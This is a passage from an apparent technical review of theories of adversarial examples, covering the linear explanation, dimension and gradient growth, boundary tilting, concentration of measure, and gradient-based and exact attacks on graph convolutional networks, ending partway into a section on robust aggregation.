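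An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this size was acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people still read the altered digits easily. Tanay and Griffin replied that these examples differ in kind from the altered panda image. The best attack on a linear classifier of 3s and 7s is visible and has a recognisable shape, roughly the average 3 minus the average 7, while the change to the panda is invisible and looks like noise when magnified. The softmax classifier's 99.9% error rate is therefore weaker evidence about deep networks than it first appears.

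Other experiments support the linear view more directly. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased $\varepsilon$ on one image, the maxout network's scores changed along a few nearly straight lines, and its answers were wrong over long unbroken ranges of $\varepsilon$ rather than in isolated pockets. They also found that adding random noise of size $\varepsilon$ to the training images left the error rate under attack at 86% to 90%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel, while training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%.

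The linear view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. An attack only needs a large enough component along a model's gradient, so models with similar gradients should share adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for the maxout network on the other two MNIST classifiers, softmax regression and the RBF network. When the maxout network and the other classifier were both wrong, softmax regression predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The deep network's mistakes thus resemble those of a linear model, although they acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain all of them.

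Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) later tried to isolate the effect of linearity in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. More weight decay clearly reduced the networks' confidence on altered digits, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, showing no consistent effect on how often the networks were wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity explains the high confidence better than it explains the errors. But weight decay makes a network's slopes gentler without making the network any less linear, so the experiment tests the effect of steepness rather than linearity.

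### How gradients grow with dimension

The formula $\varepsilon m n$ implies growth in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays the same as inputs are added. In practice it shrinks. Before training, engineers fill a network with random weights, and they use smaller ones for neurons with more inputs so that signals neither explode nor die out on the way through. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the formula for this. Consider one neuron with $d$ inputs and random weights of variance $1/d$. A typical weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the best attack moves the output by about

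$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \cdot d = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Tanay and Griffin's objection does not apply here, because the weights are scaled so that the neuron's normal output stays about constant as $d$ grows. The random weights are nearly perpendicular to the image, so the $\varepsilon$ needed to flip the output's sign shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep ReLU networks behave in the same way before training. To first order, the best attack under a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel raises the loss by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, and they showed that

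$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 \propto \sqrt{d}$$

The proof assumes that each ReLU zeroes half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that the neurons form layers which no path crosses twice. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of two divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and they must be uncorrelated within a neuron and independent between layers. Every pixel must also have the same pattern of connections to the output. Standard initialisation satisfies the conditions on the weights, and convolutional networks satisfy the last condition except near the edges of the image. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. For the networks it does cover, the rate of growth doesn't depend on how the layers are arranged.

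The growth depends on how one measures a change. The Euclidean length of each class score's gradient doesn't grow with $d$. But if the typical change per pixel stays fixed, the Euclidean length of the whole change grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the conclusion is the same.

Training destroys the independence that the proof requires, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks experimentally. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the theory predicts gradients eight times as large. After training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Networks trained on larger images were easier to fool, but their accuracy on unaltered images was the same. Copying pixels adds no information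 and doesn't make the classes harder to tell apart, so the extra fragility must come from the networks.

The growth in vulnerability with image size is also avoidable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps while staying within the budget. Stronger training flattened the growth and finally removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about the point where the growth disappeared. For a given loss of accuracy, the networks were about equally robust at every image size.

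These results seem to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's finding that enlarging images of digits did not make them easier to attack. A likely reason is that their SVM's weights came to resemble the difference between the two digits, while deep networks keep some of the randomness they were initialized with. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on new ones, and the gap between the two also grew like $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return to what they were before training.

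Their experiments also give the best evidence that a network's vulnerability depends on the size of its gradient. They trained networks in several ways, some with adversarial examples and some with direct penalties on the gradient, and attacked them with changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, whatever the training method.

### Boundary tilting

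Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier in high dimension has no adversarial examples. Their images were 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. They trained an SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated them perfectly. Its weights were nearly zero on the noise and nearly equal across the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, at which point a person can't tell the class either. Going further turns the image into a real member of the other class. This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

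Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Some combinations of pixel values vary a great deal across a dataset, and others hardly vary. Training has to place the boundary between classes correctly where the images are, but it can tilt the boundary in directions in which the images barely vary, with little effect on accuracy. A strongly tilted boundary lies close to the data, so a small step off the data crosses it.

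For a linear classifier, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, expressed this in one formula. If the two classes are equally common and have mean images $i$ and $j$, the average distance from the images to the boundary, with misclassified images counting as negative, is

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j-i\|\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the two means. The distance is greatest when the weights point straight from one mean to the other, and it falls towards zero as $\alpha$ approaches 90 degrees. Tilting can be nearly free. In an example from their earlier paper, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the answer for just 0.2% of the data. If $\alpha$ changes by the same amount, the average distance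 to the boundary falls to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin hypothesise that boundaries tilt because classifiers overfit to a few noisy training images. If so, weight decay should help, and it did for SVMs on pairs of digits. They then trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weak and with strong weight decay. The network with strong weight decay had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%, and fooling it took larger changes that looked more meaningful to a person. However, they found that weight decay helped less in deeper networks on harder images. The boundary of a deep network is curved, so no single angle describes it, and the tilting explanation is more of an analogy than a theory for these networks.

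Tilting is sometimes useful, because a direction in which images barely vary can still help predict their class. A classifier that uses such a direction becomes more accurate but less robust. The theory of non-robust features develops this idea.

### Nonlinearity along the direction of attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that a network is close to linear around each image. Their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images passes from one of a network's linear regions into another. They applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation held strictly, both images would lie in the same region, but the line crossed many regions. It also typically crossed more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction. On one of their two datasets, the median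 ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36, and for half of the images the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.76.

A network with many small regions could still be practically linear if the regions had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer regions over the same distance. These robust networks were thus more linear, which is the opposite of what one would expect if too much linearity made networks fragile.

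This is strong evidence against a network being linear around each image, but weaker evidence against the gradient as an explanation. The damage from an attack depends only on the slope along the attack's direction, while the 250% appears to cover the whole gradient, whose components in other directions can change without affecting the result. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point and still fools most networks, so that gradient must be a fair guide to where the wrong answers are. The size of the perturbation probably matters too, since a linear approximation is more accurate over the very small steps that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used.

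A theorem in a recent textbook, Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, brings several of these points together. Let a ReLU network choose between two classes by the sign of a score $\Phi(x)$, and suppose that it classifies $x$ correctly. An adversarial example exists if

$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|} < \min\{\mu(x),\,\nu(x)\}$$

The left side is the distance at which the score would reach zero if it kept its present slope. On the right, $\mu(x)$ is the distance to the nearest input whose correct class is different, and $\nu(x)$ is the distance to the edge of the current linear region. The network is vulnerable when its boundary is closer than the true one and lies within the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur's results suggest that practical attacks often leave the region, so this condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The number of inputs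 doesn't appear in the condition.

For linear classifiers, Petersen and Zech also prove a version that accounts for the angle between the classifier's boundary and the true one. A large angle allows adversarial examples even when the classifier's boundary is farther away than the true one. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white example, the two boundaries coincide, so an attacker has nothing to exploit.

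The arithmetic of the linear explanation holds despite these objections. Many small changes in well-chosen directions add up while random ones cancel, and a steep gradient makes a network easy to fool. Dimension contributes through the way engineers initialise networks, and ordinary training doesn't undo the effect. But linear behaviour in high dimension is not enough by itself to cause adversarial examples. A classifier also has to depend on something other than what determines the correct answer, and the linear explanation doesn't account for why trained networks so often do.

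### Concentration of measure

Another explanation based on high dimension concerns how inputs are spread out in space and requires no assumptions about how the classifier works. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, half of the surface lies in the northern hemisphere, and extending that hemisphere southwards by a distance of 0.1 raises its share to 55%. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the extended hemisphere covers more than 99.5% of the surface, because almost every point is close to the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Any other region covering half of the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance.

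*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to classifiers. If a classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the space, the region with other labels covers at least half, so almost every point lies within a short distance of that region. Nearly every input in the class is therefore either already misclassified or a short step from a different label. This holds for any shape of boundary, so no training method can avoid the problem.

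They proved a similar result for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so form a cube. For a random image from class $c$, the probability that it is misclassified or lies within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U_c$ is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and is larger if the images are concentrated in part of it. With $U_c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability is at least 99.97%. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 can mean shifting each value by about 0.0026, which nobody would notice.

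The guarantee is much weaker under a limit on the change to each pixel. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a negative number even for evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for attacks that change a few values by any amount. For an evenly spread class of images of that size, changing about 900 of the 150,528 values is enough in 99% of cases.

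These theorems count any nearby change of label, including a correct one. They apply even to a perfect classifier, for which a nearby image with a different label does belong to another class. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) avoids this weakness by starting from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. If the inputs are concentrated, at least half of them lie close to that 1%, and nearly all lie close to that half. Almost every input is therefore a short distance from an error. The result requires a non-negligible error rate and a distribution that is concentrated under the chosen measure of distance.

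Many standard distributions qualify. For example, if an input consists of $n$ independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the argument to poisoning, where the attacker changes the training set instead of the input. An attacker who replaces on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of $m$ independent training examples with other correctly labelled ones can turn a small chance of failure on a chosen test input into near certainty.

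Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually alike, so the images occupy a tiny fraction of the cube and $U_c$ is enormous. This is the main reason to doubt that the theorems apply to real images. To examine the problem, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible robustness, measured per pixel, stays exactly the same, because the density rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension. Ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, which agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but Shafahi and colleagues attributed the added fragility to the training.

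Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets with almost the same number of inputs per image: MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072). Classifiers were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spread over more of the input space. On this view, the complexity of the images limits robustness, and the number of pixels is a poor measure of that complexity.

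The concentration of natural images therefore has to be measured. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to estimate it from a dataset, which gives an upper limit on the robustness of any classifier with a given error rate. For changes too small to see, human vision provides a rough answer. Suppose that a person mislabels 1% of a set of photographs. Invisible changes hardly ever alter that person's answers, so only slightly more than 1% of the photographs are either mislabeled already or could be made so by such a change. If natural photographs were concentrated at that distance, the figure would be close to 100% for every classifier with a 1% error rate, including people. Concentration therefore can't explain why networks fail on invisible changes, though it may limit robustness to larger ones.

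## Linearity and high dimension in graph networks

A GCN is closer to a linear model than most image classifiers are, so the linear explanation should suit it well. The standard two-layer version has only one layer of ReLUs between its input and its scores. Nettack's surrogate removes them, which leaves the scores $\hat{A}^2XW$. These are exactly linear in the features $X$ but not in the edges. Also, an attacker who can only flip binary features can't change every feature by a small amount, as an image attacker does.

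### Flipping words

Take a target node $v$ with correct class $y$, and let $c$ be the rival class with the highest score. Write $w_i = W_{iy}-W_{ic}$ for the amount by which word $i$ favours the correct class. The surrogate's margin is

$$m_v=\sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\sum_i X_{ui}\,w_i$$

where $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ is the weight that two rounds of aggregation give to node $u$. Flipping word $i$ in paper $u$ adds or removes one term of this sum, so the margin falls by

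$$g_{ui}=[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,(2X_{ui}-1)\,w_i$$

If $g_{ui}$ is negative, the flip raises the margin and the attacker avoids it. Each flip's effect is independent of the others, so the best attack with a budget of $\Delta$ flips uses those with the $\Delta$ largest values of $g_{ui}$, and the total drop is the sum of these values. Zügner and colleagues find the values from the gradient, which for a linear function gives the exact effect of a whole flip. With several rival classes, the attacker can repeat the calculation for each one and keep the best result.

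For an image, the corresponding drop is $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which has a term for every pixel. The sum for flips has only $\Delta$ terms, however many features there are.

An example with invented weights shows the difference at the scale of Cora. Suppose the 1,433 values of $w_i$ follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and the target is an unlinked paper containing 18 of the words. An attacker who could shift every entry by 0.01, as on an image, would lower the margin by about $11s$. The six best flips lower it by about $17s$, all by adding words that strongly favour the rival class. Doubling the vocabulary to 2,866 words doubles the effect of the small shifts, since there are twice as many entries to shift. The six best flips improve only from $17s$ to $19s$, because the attacker has more words to choose from but still changes only six.

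Choosing the best change also matters less for flips than for small shifts. In this example, the best small shifts are 30 times as effective as shifts in random directions, while the six best flips are only seven times as effective as six random ones. Six flips are not a small change for this paper, since adding six words makes its word list a third longer.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the vulnerability of untrained image networks grows with the square root of the input dimension. That growth largely disappears here too. Suppose a linear classifier of $d$ binary features has random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. One flip moves the score by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a paper with $k$ words has a typical score of $\sqrt{k/d}$. As $d$ grows, both shrink at the same rate, so the number of flips needed to change the classification depends mainly on how many words the paper contains.

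Neighbours add many more entries without giving this attacker much more power. Suppose every paper near the target has four edges and the edges form no loops. The matrix $\hat{A}^2$ then gives the target a weight of 0.2, each of its four neighbours 0.08, and each of the 12 papers two steps away 0.04. The prediction depends on 17 papers and 24,361 binary entries, but with the weights above, the six best flips are all in the target's own text.

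### How many flips a GCN withstands

These calculations leave out the ReLUs. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, included them and looked for guarantees that no attack within a given budget of word flips could change a node's class.

Finding the worst possible set of flips exactly is too slow, so Zügner and Günnemann solved an easier problem whose answer is never higher than the true worst-case margin. The easier problem lets features take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces each ReLU with a region bounded by straight lines. If the resulting margin is positive, the node is safe. If it isn't, the solution often gives a set of flips that changes the real network's prediction, which proves that the node is unsafe. They applied this method to GCNs with fixed weights, allowing flips in any paper within two steps of the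 target but limiting them to 1% of the vocabulary in any one paper.

| Graph | Words in vocabulary | Average number of flips provably withstood | Nodes provably safe from 12 flips | The same after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 500 | 5.8 | 15% | 63% |
| Cora-ML | 2,879 | 16.4 | 54% | 91% |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 6.8 | 17% | 76% |

Twelve flips were provably enough to fool the GCN on about a quarter of Cora-ML's nodes and two thirds of Citeseer's. A GCN can therefore have adversarial examples without many tiny changes adding up. PubMed has the fewest words, yet its nodes withstood the fewest flips. This does not support the idea that more features make a GCN easier to fool, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only three graphs, which differ in many other ways.

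The last column shows the effect of training with a penalty on small worst-case margins. Accuracy on the unlabelled nodes stayed within a percentage point of the original. The graph, the features and the architecture stayed the same, so much of the fragility to word flips must come from ordinary training.

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, five feature changes fooled a GCN on 63% of Cora targets. The guarantees show that at most 46% of Cora-ML nodes could be vulnerable to 12 flips. The two studies used different versions of Cora and chose targets differently, but the gap strengthens the suspicion that the benchmark's feature attacks also changed edges. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* that changing features alone generally failed to change the target's class. An edge has a larger effect because, in the surrogate, it adds the summed evidence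 of every word in another paper. Attacks that change edges therefore gain strength from summation, as image attacks do.

### Small changes to continuous features

Continuous features allow an attacker to change every entry slightly, so the linear explanation applies more directly. Consider one layer that averages a node with its four neighbours:

$$h_v=\tfrac{1}{5}\left(x_v+x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4\right)$$

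If each node's features contain independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise partly cancels in the average $h_v$, leaving a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, or about $0.45\sigma$. An attacker who controls only the target and adds $\delta$ to its features changes $h_v$ by $\delta/5$. If the attacker controls all five nodes and adds the same $\delta$ to each, $h_v$ changes by the full $\delta$.

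The two-layer surrogate gives the same pattern. With the weights from the loop-free example above, these are the fractions of each change that survive aggregation:

| Change | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at every node in range | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Chosen change at the target only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Same chosen change at every node in range | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging therefore protects against noise and against an attacker who can edit only their own profile. It gives no protection against an attacker who controls the whole neighbourhood, though with two layers this means controlling 17 nodes. The protection also depends on the neighbours providing evidence for the correct class, because otherwise averaging shrinks the margin along with the attack.

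If a linear classifier sits on top of one such layer and each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$, an attacker who controls all five nodes can lower the score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same amount as for a single node with no neighbours. The attack is no stronger with five times as many inputs, just as Tanay and Griffin found when they enlarged images of digits.

More inputs widen the gap between chosen and random changes. If each node has $n$ features with weights of equal size, a chosen change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as one with random signs when the node is alone, and $\sqrt{5n}$ times as effective when the layer averages five nodes. With 500 features per node, as in PubMed, averaging five nodes raises the ratio from about 22 to 50. A graph network could therefore look very stable under random noise and still be as easy to attack as an ordinary classifier.

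The result for the third attacker depends on a separate limit for each node. If the attacker instead has a total budget $\rho$ for the Frobenius norm of the change, spreading it evenly changes each of the five nodes by $\rho/\sqrt{5}$ and moves the average by $\rho/\sqrt{5}$. Changing only the target would move the average by just $\rho/5$. However, the coordinated attack now shrinks by the same factor as random noise.

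### Why gradients mislead on edges

The surrogate isn't linear in the edges, even though it has no ReLUs. Writing $\tilde{A}=A+I$, the weight of node $u$ in the prediction for $v$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\tilde{d}_u}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde{A}_{vk}\tilde{A}_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

Each product in the sum stands for a path from $v$ to $u$ through $k$. Without the node degrees, the score would be a polynomial of degree two in the entries of $A$, or of degree $K$ with $K$ layers. The products make edges interact: if neither $v$–$k$ nor $k$–$u$ exists, the path is completed only when both are added. The node degrees make the score more nonlinear, because each new edge changes the weights of existing ones.

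Gradient attacks ignore this curvature. As *The Confidence Trap* (2026) sets out, the Fast Gradient Attack estimates the effect of flipping an edge by

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}\,M_{ij}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is $+1$ for an added edge and $-1$ for a removed one. This is the tangent-line approximation behind FGSM, but with a step of size 1 in place of a tiny $\varepsilon$.

The five-paper graph from the first section shows how large the error can be. Let the edge between papers 1 and 5 have strength $t$, with $t=0$ for no edge and $t=1$ for a full one. The margin of paper 1 is then

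$$m(t)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2+t}}-\frac{t}{\sqrt{(2+t)(1+t)}}$$

The slope at $t=0$ is $-0.795$, so the gradient estimate of the drop in margin from adding the edge is 0.795. The true drop is smaller, 0.473, because paper 5's weight falls as its degree rises.

The slope can even give the wrong sign for an edge's effect. Suppose a target paper has three neighbours with no other links, and each of these four papers contributes evidence of 1 for the correct class. The target then gains an edge to an unlinked paper with evidence of 0.45, again with one layer. The slope at zero is $+0.030$, which suggests that the edge will help the target, but adding it lowers the margin from 1.311 to 1.291. At full strength, the new paper's weight is too small for its evidence to make up for the weight that the others lose.

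Zügner and colleagues found both kinds of error in practice, and Nettack avoids them by computing each edge's effect exactly. They derived a formula that updates any entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time after one edge changes, so Nettack needn't recompute the whole matrix for each candidate. For comparison, they adapted FGSM to binary graphs. On Cora-ML, a GCN still classified 3% of targets correctly after the FGSM attack, compared with 1% after Nettack, so the errors hardly mattered there. On PolBlogs, the figures were 41% for FGSM and 6% for Nettack.

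An exact calculation for each edge still doesn't account for interactions between edges. *EvA* (2025) points out that two flips may each raise the loss alone but lower it together, or the reverse. Because Nettack picks one edge at a time, it can miss a pair of edges that do damage only in combination.

### Making gradients work

A later attack by Wu, Wang and colleagues averages gradients over a path between two inputs, a method called integrated gradients, because the gradient at a single point can miss a change in the output. In their example, the input to a ReLU rises from 0 to 1. The output also rises by 1, but the gradient at the starting point is 0 by the usual convention. Averaging the gradient over the path recovers the full change.

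If only one edge varied along the path, the average would give the exact effect of flipping it. That would require a separate path for every candidate edge, so Wu, Wang and colleagues start from a matrix of all zeros or all ones and change all entries together. The result is an approximation, but in an example with 20 steps it agreed well with the effects they found by removing edges one at a time. They then attacked 100 random nodes in each of three graphs. With ordinary gradients, their attack left 4% to 6% of the nodes correctly classified, and integrated gradients reduced this to at most 1%. Ordinary gradients were therefore good enough for most targets despite being inaccurate, because an attack can misjudge most edges and still succeed if a few damaging ones rank near the top.

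A second approach lets edges take fractional values during the search and converts them to 0 or 1 only at the end. Rounding after every step can prevent any progress. In an example from *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a gradient step raises a missing edge from 0 to 0.2, and rounding returns it to 0. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PR-BCD, which treats each fraction as the probability of flipping that edge. It keeps the expected number of flips within the budget and samples the edges to flip when the search ends. To save memory, it considers only a random block of possible edges at a time, keeping the promising ones and replacing the rest.

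Overconfidence causes another problem. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, noticed that the gradients nearly vanish when a network gives its chosen class a probability of almost 1. Their attack, SGA, divides the scores by 5 before the softmax and recomputes the gradients after every flip. A GCN still classified 2.1% of Cora targets correctly under SGA, compared with 2.4% under Nettack, which uses an exact calculation, and 32.6% under an older gradient attack that computes its gradients only once. The older attack also uses a different loss, so recomputation may not account for the whole gap.

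### How well the linear surrogate describes real networks

*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much nonlinearity contributes to a GCN's accuracy by removing it. The resulting model, Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), averages the features over the graph $K$ times and then fits a linear classifier, giving scores of $\hat{A}^KXW$. With two layers, it has the same form as Nettack's surrogate. SGC's accuracy was 81.0% on Cora, 71.9% on Citeseer and 78.9% on PubMed, compared with 81.4%, 70.9% and 79.0% for a GCN. Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of a GCN's power probably comes from repeated averaging, and little from the ReLUs.

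When classifying whole graphs, however, SGC matched a GCN but fell far behind the Graph Isomorphism Network, a GNN that can distinguish more graph structures. On a dataset of molecules, SGC's average error was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for more advanced networks. The linear surrogate may therefore be a poor guide to how vulnerable the models used for such tasks are to adversarial examples.

Similar accuracy on Cora doesn't prove that two networks compute the same thing. A model with 81.0% accuracy and one with 81.4% could disagree on more than a third of the papers if their mistakes never overlapped. Attacks that transfer between the models are better evidence, because they show that the same changes cause errors in both.

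Li, Xie and colleagues computed attacks on SGC and tested them on five kinds of network, retraining each on the altered graph. They targeted 1,000 random test nodes and allowed as many changes as each target had edges. The table gives the percentage of Cora targets classified correctly. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and Cluster-GCN is a GCN that trains on clusters of nodes. The random attack adds edges to nodes in other classes or removes edges within the target's class.

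| Attack | SGC | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Cluster-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Random, on the target's edges | 58.4 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| SGA, on the target's edges | 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |
| SGA, through neighbours | 46.2 | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 57.1 |

SGC and the GCN differ mainly in the ReLUs, and their accuracy under direct attack differed by only 0.6 percentage points. The ReLUs mattered more when the attack had to work through neighbours, where the GCN was ten points more accurate. GAT and GraphSAGE resisted direct attacks better than the GCN, which suggests that how a network combines neighbours matters more than whether it is linear. The attack still fooled every network on far more targets than the random attack did, so all five must share much of the weakness.

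Transfer results can't show how much damage an attack misses by relying on a surrogate. To measure this, Geisler and colleagues compared SGA with PR-BCD, which computes its gradients on the network under attack. The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack fooled with the network's weights fixed. Each cell gives PR-BCD first and SGA second, and the budget is a fraction of the target's degree. The large graph is a citation network of about 169,000 papers.

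| Network and graph | One quarter | One half | Full degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora-ML | 38 / 36 | 65 / 51 | 96 / 82 |
| SGC, Cora-ML | 45 / 37 | 57 / 43 | 97 / 95 |
| GCN, large graph | 92 / 58 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 98 |
| SGC, large graph | 91 / 83 | 97 / 94 | 100 / 94 |

PR-BCD did better than SGA in every case, even on SGC, which is linear, so nonlinearity can't account for the whole difference. Geisler and colleagues suggest that SGA misses some damaging edges because it searches only a small part of the graph. The clearest sign of a mismatch between the surrogate and the GCN is on the large graph with the smallest budget, where PR-BCD's lead was 34 points on the GCN but only eight on SGC. On Cora-ML, with a budget of half the node's degree, the lead was 14 points on both models.

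The linear surrogate thus approximates a GCN well enough to find most of its adversarial examples on citation networks, though it overestimates how many edges an attacker needs to change. This supports the linear explanation's claim that a network can be fragile without being highly nonlinear. But the attacks work by changing a few whole edges, so they don't support its claim that fragility comes from many tiny changes adding up over a large number of inputs.

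### Concentration of measure and edge flips

Graphs seem ideal for the concentration argument. The largest connected part of Cora has 2,485 papers, according to Li, Xie and colleagues, so there are $n=3{,}086{,}370$ pairs of papers that could share an edge. If the pairs were independent, the result of Mahloujifar and colleagues would imply that almost any graph is within about $\sqrt{n}\approx 1{,}760$ edge flips of one on which the classifier makes an error.

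A more exact figure requires some assumptions. Suppose that someone draws each edge at random, independently of the others, while the nodes' words, their correct topics and the network's weights stay fixed. Let $q$ be the probability that the network misclassifies the target in such a graph, and let $D$ be the number of edge flips needed to reach a graph in which it does. Flipping one edge changes $D$ by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent parts, then gives an upper limit on the average of $D$:

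$$\mathbb{E}[D]\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{q}}$$

With $q=1/6$, close to a GCN's error rate on Cora, the limit is about 1,660 flips, or about a third of the 5,069 edges in Cora's largest connected component. In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, changing one edge was enough for a successful attack on about 80% of nodes.

The comparison makes the theory look worse than it is, because McDiarmid's inequality ignores how rare edges are. If the random graph has 5,069 edges on average, most pairs of nodes are almost never connected, and the graphs vary much less than the inequality allows for. Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance of each part, lowers the limit to about 135 flips. The calculation can accommodate homophily because it allows different pairs to have different probabilities. It doesn't account for dependence between edges, such as the tendency of two papers that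 cite a third to cite each other.

Both limits also treat the whole graph as relevant, although a two-layer GCN uses only the part near the target. If only the target's own edges are random, with an average of 4.08, and the network is still wrong in one sixth of cases, the limit is about 4.5 flips. This is within the range of one to five edges changed in the experiments, but it is also enough to delete every edge of an average paper. Concentration is informative when the square root of the number of varying parts in an input is a small fraction of that number, and four edges are too few for this.

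For a paper with 100 edges on average, the same calculation gives about 20 flips. The increase fits the finding that well-connected nodes are harder to fool. But 20 is only an upper limit on the average number of flips needed, so the argument can't explain why flipping a single edge is so often enough for the ordinary papers in Cora.

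## Averaging over neighbours as a source of fragility

Adding an edge puts all of another node's information into the target's aggregation. The damage depends on how the network combines that node with the existing neighbours, and a GCN takes a weighted average of them. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, suggested that this average helps make GNNs fragile, because one extreme neighbour can shift it a long way. A year later Chen and colleagues used the idea to explain why structural attacks on GCNs succeed. Both groups used tools from robust statistics, which studies how to summarise data when some values are badly wrong.

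### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a summary, such as a mean, is the smallest fraction of bad values that can move it arbitrarily far. Suppose there are $n$ honest values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an attacker adds one more, $t$. The mean becomes

$$\frac{x_1+\dots+x_n+t}{n+1}$$

The attacker can make this as large as they like by increasing $t$. One bad value is enough, so the breakdown point of the mean is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest possible. The same holds for a GCN's weighted average, because every neighbour has a positive weight.

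The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. If the attacker adds fewer than $n$ values to the $n$ honest ones, more than half are honest, so the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values. The attacker must add at least $n$ values to move it arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/2. No sensible summary can do better, because we can't tell from the values alone which half is honest.

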